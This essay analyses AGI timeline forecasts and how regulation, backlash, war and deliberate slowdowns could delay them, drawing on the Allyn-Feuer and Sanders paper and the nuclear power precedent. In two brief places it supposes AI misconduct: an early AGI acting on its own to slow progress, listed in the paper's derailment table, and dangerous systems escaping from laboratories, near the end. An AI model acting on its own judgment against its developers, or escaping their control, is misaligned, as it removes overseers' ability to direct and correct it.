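Forecasters who expected an early restriction cited new EU powers due to take effect in August 2026 and Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a later restriction argued that voluntary restraint by companies makes state action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may publish it.

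The same experts expect a government to block some model's release around 2030, decades before their median date for AGI, yet they still think AGI is more likely than not this century. They evidently don't expect such restrictions to stop the field. That is reasonable up to a point, because a developer barred from selling a model can keep using it for research, and a rival's model may pass the same review.

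The panel's forecasts have underestimated technical progress. In Wave 8, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Mythos. Panelists gave their AGI dates about six months before METR reported on the speed of research at Anthropic, so they would probably give earlier dates now.

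Predictions on Metaculus, a site where anyone can submit forecasts, give earlier dates. As of February 2026, its roughly 1,800 participants expected "weakly general AI" in February 2028 and "general AI" in July 2033, according to *Futures of Intelligence*. Sarma and colleagues write that such forecasts have moved from 50 years away to five, even where the definition includes a robotics test and so covers more than cognitive work. Participants are also predicting when each milestone will be reached, so they should allow for bans, wars and shortages. But Metaculus defines both milestones by what a system can do, so slow adoption would not delay either.

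### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The most alarming recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. An AI company reaches this milestone roughly when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers with no AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. TED-AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work, so it goes beyond AGI, which only has to match people.

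These dates are much earlier than the group's previous ones. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians for an easier milestone, an "automated coder" that the leading AI company would value more than its human software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's January 2029 and Eli Lifland's January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance of reaching the milestone by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. The group changed its dates in November mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which it inferred that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times. Even the group's most aggressive August forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by then.

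A simple calculation in the August update shows what such forecasts take into account. It starts from how much AI speeds up programmers, which Kokotajlo put at 2 times. It assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months and that the automated coder arrives when the speed-up reaches 20 times. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Kokotajlo's own forecast was somewhat earlier because it drew on a fuller model and other evidence. A court order or a fall in the stock market would affect this calculation only by changing the speed of programming.

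The group knows this and states a condition, though not everywhere. The prediction for 2027 comes with the words "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The next sentence, which gives the 35 to 65% figure, does not repeat them, but the condition still applies because *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, had already made all the group's later forecasts "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible", with no government intervention to slow AI down. The group thought this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were.

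Their earlier forecasts are harder to interpret. The forecasters admitted that their supporting documents had implied an adjustment for non-technical delays, but that they "hadn't thought much about this" and some of them had assumed the opposite. So for more than a year, readers of some of the most discussed AGI forecasts could not have known whether the dates allowed for a slowdown. Readers can still easily miss the condition, because the full title of the November post leaves it out and says that it "looks like" an intelligence explosion will happen in 2027.

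War and shortage get less attention. The group's full model includes trends in compute, so its results would reflect a gradual shortage of chips, but not a war that suddenly stopped chip production.

Forecasters may also hope to prevent what they predict. Lifland and colleagues say that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, it is urgent to pause or slow development, ideally by international agreement. If governments took that advice, 2027 would pass without the predicted system, but the forecast would not have been wrong, because it assumed that development would not be paused or slowed.

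Some readers reject the dates on technical grounds. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. AI that beats experts in every field may also require data from those fields, which a fast researcher cannot produce by reasoning alone, and METR did not study the step from automated research to such AI. This objection is strong against the TED-AI figure but weak against the researcher forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and adds that pacing or a pause would delay all these dates.

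A more cautious forecast, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), concludes that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. It reviews existing forecasts, then checks whether a lack of compute, data or better algorithms would make continued progress implausible. It has a similar gap, because it does not check whether legislation or public opposition would do so.

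Company leaders have mostly given earlier dates for AGI than outside experts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, now expects it within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Shane Legg uses a lower threshold, which he calls minimal AGI, and in November he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg. Brief public statements like these rarely make clear whether the speaker has allowed for a new law or a slowdown.

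AI company leaders have a better forecasting record than their reputation suggests. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18. But nothing outside the technology stopped AI development during the period studied, so the comparison tests how well people judged the technology, not whether they could foresee a ban or a financial crisis.

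### From a conditional forecast to an overall one

A conditional forecast becomes an overall one when someone adds two numbers to it: the chance that the condition fails, and the chance of AGI if it does. Suppose AGI by some date is 50% likely without a slowdown and 10% likely with one, and a slowdown is 20% likely. The overall chance is then

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

These inputs are illustrative, as are those in the table, which shows how the answer moves when they change.

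| AGI by the date if nobody slows development | AGI by the date with a slowdown | Chance of a slowdown | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 48% |
| 90% | 10% | 20% | 74% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

A mild slowdown, as in the third row, hardly changes the overall chance of AGI. Raising the chance of a severe slowdown from 20% to 50% lowers that overall chance by 12 percentage points in the rows where AGI is 50% likely without one, and by 24 points in the rows where it is 90% likely. So the stronger the technical case for AGI, the more a forecast depends on politics.

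With the same illustrative inputs for a slowdown, the AI Futures Project's range of 35 to 65% would become 30 to 54%.

The calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether or not AGI is technically close, which may be wrong. In a simple example, developers would reach AGI by the date in half of all futures (the "fast" ones) if nothing slowed them down, and a slowdown would make them miss the date in four out of five of those. If a slowdown is 20% likely in every future, the overall chance of AGI by the date is 42%, as before. But rapid progress might frighten governments into acting, making a slowdown 35% likely in the fast futures and 5% likely in the slow ones. The average is still 20%, but the overall chance falls to 36%, because slowdowns now happen mostly in futures where AGI would otherwise arrive by the date. If governments instead need time to pass laws, so that a slowdown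 is 5% likely in the fast futures and 35% likely in the slow ones, the overall chance rises to 48%.

In December 2026, Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* reported the results of a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. The panel gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing, whether voluntary or required by law, would delay TED-AI by a year or more. When Oscar added the panel's whole range of possible delays to the AI Futures Project's forecasts, their median dates moved back by seven to nine months. The average delay was about eight months but the median only about four, so a small chance of very long delays accounts for much of the effect.

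Even a shift of seven to nine months can considerably change the odds for a particular year. In Oscar's rough example, someone who puts the chance that TED-AI will not arrive by the end of 2028 at 20% without pacing might raise it to 40% after accounting for pacing.

Oscar's method assumes that pacing is equally likely on fast and slow timelines. Oscar doubts this and expects pacing to be more likely on slow ones, because the extra time they give governments would matter more than the alarm that fast progress causes. In that case, pacing would lengthen long timelines more than short ones. The panel considered only deliberate delay, so any delay from a collapse in funding, a shortage of electricity or a war over chip supplies would be added to the seven to nine months.

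## A calculation that multiplies ten conditions for AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) tried to combine all the obstacles, technical and non-technical, in a single calculation. Their paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the chance at 0.4%. They wrote it for a contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose judges had estimated between about 10% and 45%. Neither author doubted that AGI was possible. Sanders worked at OpenAI at the time, and Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK.

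The paper's low figure is for transformative AGI, which is much harder to reach than AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Transformative AGI must also do physical tasks, cost no more than about $25 an hour, and be in use by firms at scale before 2043. A superhuman system that was very expensive to run would not count, and neither would cheap AI that could do only half of all work.

### The ten probabilities

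The paper lists ten conditions that must all hold. Each probability is supposed to assume that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Probability | Main basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent good enough algorithms | 60% | Progress was fast, but AI was unreliable and self-driving cars had taken far longer than predicted |
| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | People need 20 to 30 years to learn skilled work, much of it by trial and error |
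| Running AI costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | Matching the brain on 2023 chips would have cost at least $250,000 an hour |
| Firms build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | Robots were poor but improving |
| Industry produces enough chips and power | 46% | Nobody knew how much AGI would need |
| Regulation does not derail AGI | 70% | A guess that people would want the economic benefits |
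| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | An early AGI might warn people to stop, or act to slow progress |
| War does not derail AGI | 70% | A 40% chance of severe war, with a 75% chance that it delays AGI past the deadline |
| Pandemics do not derail AGI | 90% | A 5% risk from natural pandemics and 5% from engineered ones |
| Depression does not derail AGI | 95% | A 10% chance of a depression, half of which would cause a long enough delay |

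Multiplying them gives the headline figure:

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

The first five conditions are technical and industrial. Together they have a probability of about 1.1%:

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 ≈ 0.011

The other five concern derailments, events that would push AGI past the deadline. The chance of avoiding all of them is about 38%:

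0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.377

The low estimate comes mostly from the technical and industrial conditions. If nothing could derail AGI, the estimated probability would rise from 0.4% to only 1.1%. If the technical and industrial conditions were certain to be met and the risks of derailment were unchanged, it would rise to 38%.

The cost condition lowers the final probability the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second. The best AI chip of 2023 performed about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second and cost perhaps $2.50 an hour to rent in bulk. Matching a brain would therefore have taken between 100,000 and a million chips, at $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. To leave room for training and robot bodies within a budget of $25 an hour, they required the cost of computing to fall by a factor of at least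 100,000.

They expected better chips to bring only a tenfold to hundredfold improvement. The rest had to come from AI that needs far less computation than a brain. Since they had little idea how much it would need, they gave equal weight to ten possibilities, ranging from a hundred-thousandth of a brain's computation or less to 100,000 times a brain's computation or more. Combining these with their forecast for chips gave a probability of 16%. About 10 of those 16 percentage points come from the lowest of the ten possibilities.

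They treated the supply of chips and electricity in a similar way. The 46% is an average over seven equally likely levels of need, measured in wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) and large one-gigawatt power plants.

| Wafers needed | Power plants needed | Chance of getting both |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | Under 1 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 98% |
| 1 million | 10 | 86% |
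| 10 million | 100 | 34% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | Under 1% |
| Over 1 billion | Over 10,000 | Under 1% |

Almost anyone who knew what AGI needed would put the chance of meeting this condition close to 0% or 100%, rather than at 46%.

### Which figures are out of date

Progress since 2023 has removed many of the reasons to doubt that suitable algorithms will be found. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought something fundamental was missing, and cited AI's failure to handle unusual situations in driving and radiology. By late 2026, models could finish software tasks that take a person about a week, work out the rules of unfamiliar games and help solve open problems in mathematics. Reliability is still a weakness, as GPT-6 Astra's low score on simulated office processes shows. A reasonable probability for this condition today might be 90%.

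The paper's argument about learning has also become less convincing, at least for work done on a computer. It describes an AI chef that must bake a hundred soufflés one after another, improving each time, and so learns no faster than a person. Critics replied in 2023 that thousands of copies of an AI can practise at once and share what they learn. Claude's rapid improvement on Anthropic's hardest coding tasks is also hard to reconcile with the idea that AI would need decades of training. The soufflé argument still applies to some extent where feedback is slow and comes from the real world, as it does for a manager building relationships with staff and customers. I would put the chance of meeting this condition at roughly 80%.

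The premise behind the cost figure now looks wrong by several orders of magnitude for work that models can already do. Companies now sell models that complete week-long programming tasks, which they could not do at $250,000 an hour. In 2023 a critic pointed out that AI already matched people at some visual tasks with a tiny fraction of the computation that the brain estimate implied. The authors replied that lowering the estimate by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. A system that did nearly all valuable work could still be much more expensive than today's models, so 70% seems high enough.

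None of this evidence concerns robots, so it gives no reason to change their 60%. Better software hasn't added any chip factories or power plants either. But if AI turns out to need little computation, the largest needs in the table above become implausible. The average over the four smallest needs is 79%.

The next table shows the result recalculated with these judgements. The revised inputs are illustrative, and every row keeps the paper's estimate of a 38% chance of avoiding derailment.

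| Assumptions | Technical and industrial conditions | Overall chance by 2043 |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's figures | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Algorithms 90%, learning 80%, cost 70% | 14% | 5% |
| The same, with chips and power at 80% | 24% | 9% |
| The same, without any need for robots | 40% | 15% |
| Only algorithms (90%) and learning (80%) are necessary | 72% | 27% |

The last row is roughly the chance of AI that matches people across most cognitive work, regardless of what it costs or how few firms use it. Even with the 2023 probabilities, that chance is 9%, more than 20 times the chance of transformative AGI.

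The importance of derailment changes even more than the totals. Removing every derailment adds less than one percentage point to the chance of transformative AGI with the paper's figures, but 45 points with those in the last row. Derailments, like a deliberate slowdown, matter more when the technical case is stronger.

These updates raise each figure separately, although the same development could raise several at once. In discussions after the paper was published, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed with one of their main critics that they disagreed most about how much AI would speed up its own development. The two authors had argued from history that the effect would be gradual. Steam engines helped miners dig coal to power more steam engines, and engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but neither caused a sudden explosion of progress. METR's study of Anthropic supports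 the critics' view, though it covers only one company and does not show that the acceleration will continue.

### Why linked conditions change the answer

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten numbers below one nearly always gives a small result. To show that they had not rigged the method, they also used it to estimate the probability of AGI by 2100 and got 41%. Most of the technical probabilities rise because researchers have more time. They drop the learning condition because an AI invented in 2060 could train for decades and still be ready by 2100.

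That is a good answer to the charge that the method can only produce tiny numbers, but it doesn't show that the figures for 2043 are right. The same structure can give a bad answer when the probabilities don't take earlier successes into account. The paper cites an example from 2015, when Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which makes about 2% overall. Trump won, and 50% was probably too low for the sixth stage, because a candidate who has survived five has shown unusual strength.

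Some readers objected that probabilities can be multiplied only if the events are independent. This is a mistake. For any two events,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The rule works however closely A and B are linked, provided that the second number is the probability of B once A has happened. Suppose each of five conditions would have a 50% chance on its own. If they are unrelated, the chance of meeting all five is 3%. If each condition after the first is 90% likely once the earlier ones are met, the chance is 33%. A forecaster who uses 50% throughout in the second case underestimates the chance by a factor of about ten.

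The technical conditions do seem to be linked. A better algorithm can make AI cheaper to run, which reduces the number of chips it needs, and may also make robots more capable. The authors replied that they had allowed for this, and that their forecast for chip production would have been much lower than 46% without assuming success on the earlier conditions.

The calculation allows for the dependence between its conditions, but probably not enough. Most of the 16% for cost comes from futures in which AI needs very little computation. Yet the 46% for chips and power gives equal weight to needing over a billion wafers and needing under 100,000. If AI is already cheap enough to meet the cost condition, the smaller wafer numbers should get more weight.

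Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest a simple correction for readers who think that some conditions stand or fall together, which is to keep the least likely one and set the others to 100%. Treating all five technical and industrial conditions this way leaves only the 16% for cost:

0.16 × 0.377 ≈ 0.06

The result is 6%, about 15 times the headline figure, with the paper's estimates for cost and derailment unchanged. This is an extreme case, since a software breakthrough does not guarantee good robot hands.

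Derailments may be linked too. When a reader complained of double counting, the authors answered that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century looked fairly independent to them, and that they had tried to estimate the chance of each derailment assuming the others did not happen. The reader replied that the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War seemed to form a chain. The most likely derailments each have a 30% chance, so if all the derailments fell within the same 30% of possible futures, the chance of avoiding them all would be 70% instead of 38%. The true figure may lie between the two.

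### Missing paths and disputed conditions

Even perfect conditional probabilities give the wrong answer if some of the conditions are unnecessary. A critic illustrated this with five uncertain quantities, each with an even chance of being above its average. If they are independent, the chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that their *sum* is above average can still be 1 in 2, because a high value of one makes up for a low value of another. In the same way, very good software could make up for mediocre chips.

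The authors replied that they had not made this mistake, because they had multiplied conditional probabilities. That accounts for links between conditions, but not for conditions that can substitute for each other. The paper does allow for one important substitution, since its cost condition adds together the gains from chips and software. It allows less for others. For instance, a sufficiently intelligent AI might manage with clumsy robots or direct human workers to do physical tasks. The authors fairly replied that hiring people to do a job does not automate it, so directing human workers wouldn't count under their definition.

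Another objection was that the calculation includes shocks that slow AI down but leaves out shocks that speed it up. If a depression can derail AGI, an investment boom might put it back on course. One critic supposed that there were three kinds of helpful shock, each with a 5% chance of rescuing a world that would otherwise miss 2043. The chance that at least one occurs is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

Because the paper puts about 99% of futures off course, this small allowance raises the overall chance of transformative AGI to about 14%. With 1% for each kind of shock, the chance would still be about 3%. The critic conceded that rescue might be harder than derailment, because a world off course may be decades behind, while one on course may have only months to spare. The authors agreed that including such scenarios was very reasonable and would give much higher numbers.

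That concession is more damaging than it may appear. An estimate as low as 0.4% is fragile because almost any neglected possibility is larger. Suppose someone is 90% confident in the calculation but thinks there is a 10% chance that its structure is wrong, in which case transformative AGI would be 30% likely. The combined estimate is

0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 30% ≈ 3.4%

Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the calculation is wrong. When a reader raised model error, the authors answered that 0.4% already reflected their uncertainty. That figure accounts for their uncertainty about the ten conditions, but makes little allowance for the chance that they chose the wrong ones.

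Critics also said that some of the probabilities seemed to describe the world of 2023 rather than a world on the way to transformative AGI. The figure for depression starts from a historical rate of about one in 200 years. By the time AI did a fifth of all work, investors might be very reluctant to abandon it, so the historical rate might be a poor guide. The figure for war relies heavily on the concentration of advanced chip production in Taiwan, even though the condition for chips and power assumes that industry has expanded production enormously. The authors accepted the criticism about Taiwan and said that their estimate for it might be too high.

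A related complaint was that if AI meets the technical and industrial conditions only just before 2043, hardly any time remains for a war to derail it afterwards. The authors clarified that the derailments come earlier. They first estimate a 1.1% chance of transformative AGI if nothing derails it, and then a 38% chance that a world on that course escapes derailment. This is a sensible way to read the paper, but it makes the 38% depend heavily on how long transformative AGI takes to develop.

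### How the risk of derailment depends on time

The 62% chance of derailment covers roughly 20 years. A shorter period leaves less time for something to go wrong. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of at least one derailment within *t* years is

1 − 0.377^(*t*/20)

This gives about 5% for one year, 14% for three, 22% for five and 39% for ten. In December 2026, 16 years remained before the deadline, and the figure for that period is 54%.

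Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advised anyone who expected transformative AGI within five or ten years to use much lower derailment figures. For their own figures, they assumed that if it arrived by 2043, it would probably arrive in the last five years, when even a modest delay could make it miss the deadline.

An early arrival would also reduce the risk by leaving time to recover. If developers were on course for 2030 and a war delayed them by four years, they would still finish well before 2043. For the same reason, the paper's risk of derailment falls to 28% for 2100. Although 77 years would contain more wars and depressions than 20, only an interruption lasting decades would delay AGI past that date.

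The weak part of the 14% figure for three years is its assumption of constant risk. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect war and regulation to become more likely as AGI approaches, because AGI threatens jobs and the balance of power between states. If they are right, some of the risk depends on how close AGI is, and a shorter timeline concentrates that risk in fewer years without removing it. The table compares constant risk with an extreme case in which regulation, war and delay caused by AI keep their full 20-year probabilities.

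| Derailment | Over 20 years | Over 3 years, constant risk | Over 3 years, risk tied to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| Delay caused by AI | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| War | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| Pandemic | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Depression | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Any of them | 62% | 14% | 57% |

The extreme case overstates the danger of war. Before any adjustment for AGI, the paper's tentative estimates were about 30% for a Chinese attack on Taiwan and about 10% for a global war, with some overlap. Its final estimate for severe war was 40%, so most of that risk existed without AGI and should be smaller over fewer years. If 30 of the 40 points are background risk, the total for three years falls from 57% to about 47%.

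Regulation is harder to classify, because a three-year timeline could alarm governments into acting or leave them too little time to legislate. Reclassifying only regulation, from a constant risk to one tied to AGI, raises the three-year total risk from 14% to 36%. That increase depends on a 30% estimate for regulation, which is a guess. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used other people's forecasts for war and pandemics and a historical rate for depressions, but had nothing comparable for regulation.

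## Public backlash, law and the comparison with nuclear power

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave regulation a 30% chance of derailing transformative AGI but did not describe how that would happen. Trevor Klee had described one way in 2022, in an essay for a prize run by the FTX Future Fund, a grant-making body. The fund put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20% and offered $1.5 million to anyone who could bring its estimate below 3%. Klee's own estimate was 2%, which he reached without assuming any technical failure. His essay does not define AGI, but the argument fits this section's definition, which is AI that matches people across most cognitive work.

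### From one accident to decades of delay

Less capable systems will come before AGI, and firms will let them make decisions that people used to make. Klee expects one of these systems to eventually cause an accident that gets heavy news coverage. Fear of AI would then spread from a few specialists to the general public, and protesters would push politicians to act. New rules would make AI slow and expensive to develop. Investors who doubted they could ever sell the results would stop funding the research, delaying AGI by decades.

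Some of the accidents Klee imagines are fairly small. In one, an AI security system keeps a school locked during a shooting, when students need to get out. Parents demand that a person be able to override any such system, and legislators extend the rule to all AI, which makes it impossible to build AI that plans and acts independently. In another, a drug cartel uses AI to design new kinds of methamphetamine, the federal drug agency claims authority over AI, and routine research then requires months of paperwork. Klee admits that none of these accidents would end AI development, but they could make a new model as costly to develop as a new drug or, if children died, as a new nuclear plant.

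A military accident could have the same effect. If an autonomous weapon killed the wrong people, the government might start to treat AI as a military technology. Civilians would then find it as hard to work on AI as on artillery, and progress would slow to the pace of weapons procurement.

A common objection is that China would keep developing AI anyway. Klee replies that Chinese officials would hear Western officials describe AI as a possible rival to governments, and would suppress it to protect their own control. The Chinese government has accepted large economic losses to keep control before, as when it cracked down on its technology companies.

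Klee gave the figure of 2% for the sake of the contest, while doubting that anyone could put an exact probability on the question. To reduce the probability from 20% to 2%, a backlash would have to prevent AGI in nine out of ten of the futures in which it would otherwise arrive by 2043. The argument has about five steps: an accident, public opposition, heavy regulation, a loss of investment, and a delay that lasts past 2043. For all five to happen 90% of the time, each must be about 98% likely once the earlier ones have happened. If each is 80% likely, the chance of all five is only 33%.

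However, the sequence can start more than once. If every widely reported accident had a 10% chance of leading to a lasting halt, ten independent accidents would lead to one about 65% of the time. Real accidents would probably not be independent, because people who have seen nine of them pass without a halt may take little notice of the tenth.

### Stigma without new law

In 2023, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller proposed a version of the backlash argument that hardly depends on legislation. He expects the public to come to see AI research as evil, and lists three likely triggers. One is unemployment, particularly among lawyers, accountants and programmers, who have the education and savings to organise a movement. The others are sexual uses of AI, such as fake pornography of real people, and violence by criminals or terrorists who take over AI systems.

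Stigma would then deprive developers of staff, money and services. Researchers would leave the field because friends and partners shunned them, and most could find other well-paid work in computing. Some investors who already avoid tobacco and weapons might avoid AI too. If a large company owned an AI laboratory, its share price could fall until it closed or sold the laboratory. Banks, law firms and chip suppliers might refuse to deal with AI companies. Laws would be easier to pass once most people agreed with them, and easier to enforce because colleagues and neighbours would report anyone who broke them. Miller's precedents include chemical weapons, which governments banned after the public saw what gas did in the First World War.

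Miller's version has the advantage of not needing any parliament to agree. But it needs intense disgust at a product that, unlike mustard gas, a great many people use and like. Losing researchers would also harm a company less than it once did. If METR is right that AI already speeds up research at Anthropic considerably, a company could keep going with fewer people.

A mass movement against AI might also have little time to stop AGI. By the time AI can replace enough lawyers and programmers to start such a movement, its developers may be close to AGI.

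### What happened to nuclear power

Klee's main precedent is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. It came less than two weeks after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about an attempted cover-up of a near-disaster at a reactor. Nobody died in the accident, and almost everyone who had left the area was home within three weeks. Even so, 65,000 people protested in Washington in May and 200,000 in New York in September. According to Klee, nuclear construction around the world peaked that year, and the United States authorised no new reactors until 2012, although electricity sales "just about doubled" in the meantime.

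Official records support most of this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensing History 1955–2024* lists two construction permits for 1979. The US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists the same two and then none up to 2003. Klee exaggerates the growth in electricity sales somewhat. They rose 80%, from 2,071 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 to 3,726 billion in 2011, according to EIA's *Electricity End Use, 1949-2011*. Whether the claim about a world peak is right depends on what is counted. WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, reports that the number of reactors under construction peaked in 1979 but that construction starts peaked in 1976.

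The bigger problem is the claim that the accident caused the decline. Orders are a better guide than permits to what electricity companies wanted, because a company orders a reactor before it gets permission to build one. EIA's figures show that orders had collapsed years before the accident:

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 |
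| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

Annual reactor orders fell by 95% between 1973 and 1978. By the end of 1978, electricity companies had also cancelled 53 of the 124 reactors they would eventually cancel (43%). Hultman and Koomey (2013) put the share at 40%. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 did not change the pace of cancellations much: companies cancelled 46 reactors in the five years before 1979 and 54 in the five years from 1979 on.

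Koomey and Hultman examined the causes in an earlier article, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011). They point out that companies later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, but after the oil shocks of the 1970s it grew by only about 3%. Companies that had planned for the old rate ended up with too many power stations. They normally aim for 15 to 20% more capacity than they need at peak demand, but by 1975 they had 35% more.

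Interest rates then rose to about 20% around 1980, which is ruinous for a plant that takes a decade to build and earns nothing until finished. Some builders had made matters worse by starting work with as little as 10% of the design complete. A 1978 law also opened the market to independent power producers, so investors rather than customers bore the risk of cost overruns. France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays, though they had no comparable accident.

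Koomey and Hultman conclude that these other factors together did more than Three Mile Island to prevent new orders. They accept that the accident led to stricter rules, which raised costs for reactors already under construction, and they doubt that anyone can work out the exact share of blame.

Regulation still mattered. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, published soon after the accident, reported that the cost of building a reactor had more than doubled, partly because of inflation and partly because of tighter government rules. Concerns about safety and the environment had helped lengthen the average construction time from about seven years in 1970 to twelve. So public unease and new rules were already slowing the industry before the accident. Requirements for AI could build up gradually in the same way, delaying AGI without any single event that forecasters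 would recognise as a derailment.

The nuclear industry had also lost most of its new customers before the accident at Three Mile Island. In 2026, AI companies had plenty of demand, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-6 Astra partly because it lacked processing power. Politicians find it harder to shut down a business when its customers are asking for more. The comparison with nuclear power would be much closer if a serious AI accident happened during a slump in demand or investment.

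Nuclear plants kept operating after 1979, and companies finished many of the plants they had begun building. The number of operable American reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, and their output more than doubled. A similar halt in AI would leave today's models in use, and their use could keep spreading for years. The halt would prevent AGI only if it came before anyone had built AGI.

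The rest of the world did not follow the United States. The International Atomic Energy Agency's list *Under Construction* (2026) showed 77 reactors being built in July 2026. China was building 37 of them and the United States none. The nuclear case gives no support to Klee's prediction about China, but it doesn't refute it either, because the prediction rests on the Communist Party's fear of losing control, and a reactor does not threaten the party.

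### Other technologies that institutions have held back

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher who has studied technologies that societies chose not to develop, thinks the history of nuclear power is less unusual than it looks. After 1978, no new American nuclear plant was built for 45 years, yet ordinary life continued without the war or dictatorship that someone in 1978 might have expected from such a long halt. Heninger thinks AI could likewise be held back while the rest of society carries on. He blames the nuclear decline on regulation that only got stricter, but orders for new plants collapsed before 1979, which suggests that regulation is at most part of the explanation.

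His other cases vary. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), although no law explicitly forbids it. Regulators have made it very difficult to test vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers. One researcher, in China, genetically modified human beings, and the authorities arrested him. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them.

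AI resembles these technologies in some ways. The leading work happens in a few cities, and several steps in the supply chain depend on one or a few companies. Heninger doubts that researchers would simply move abroad if one country banned their work, because a centre of innovation needs capital, skilled people and reliable law, and is hard to rebuild elsewhere. Governments also cannot be sure that AGI would deliver the wealth its developers promise, so they may still decide not to allow it.

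But AI is much easier to copy than a reactor. Once a developer has trained a system, anyone who obtains the files can run it on suitable computers. Researchers can also work remotely, and a country or company that broke a ban might gain an enormous economic advantage. Few of Heninger's cases offered a comparable reward; for example, a country would not get rich by secretly infecting volunteers to test a vaccine.

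His most worrying example for anyone who hopes to stop AI is biological weapons, which the Soviet Union kept developing after signing treaties not to. A government might likewise sign a treaty against AI research and continue it in secret.

Most of the halts on Heninger's list lasted about 50 years, and a halt that long on AGI would prove nearly every current forecast of it wrong. He acknowledges that most technologies never face a ban and that successful bans take a concerted effort. His list is good evidence that a halt is possible but much weaker evidence of how likely one is, because it consists largely of technologies that people managed to hold back.

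### Research inside companies

The main reply to such predictions is that regulators mostly deal with products, whereas AGI would come out of research inside companies. Politicians can easily become angry about software that influences their voters, but they are less likely to care about something a company is testing and has not released. Much of the research also relies on published papers and software that anyone can download, which governments have no good way to control. On this view, politicians will take an interest only after dangerous systems start to escape from laboratories, which may be too late.

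The usual answer is that large training runs are easy to detect because they need a great deal of electricity and huge numbers of specialised chips from a handful of suppliers. A government could find the data centres and count the chips without understanding the code.

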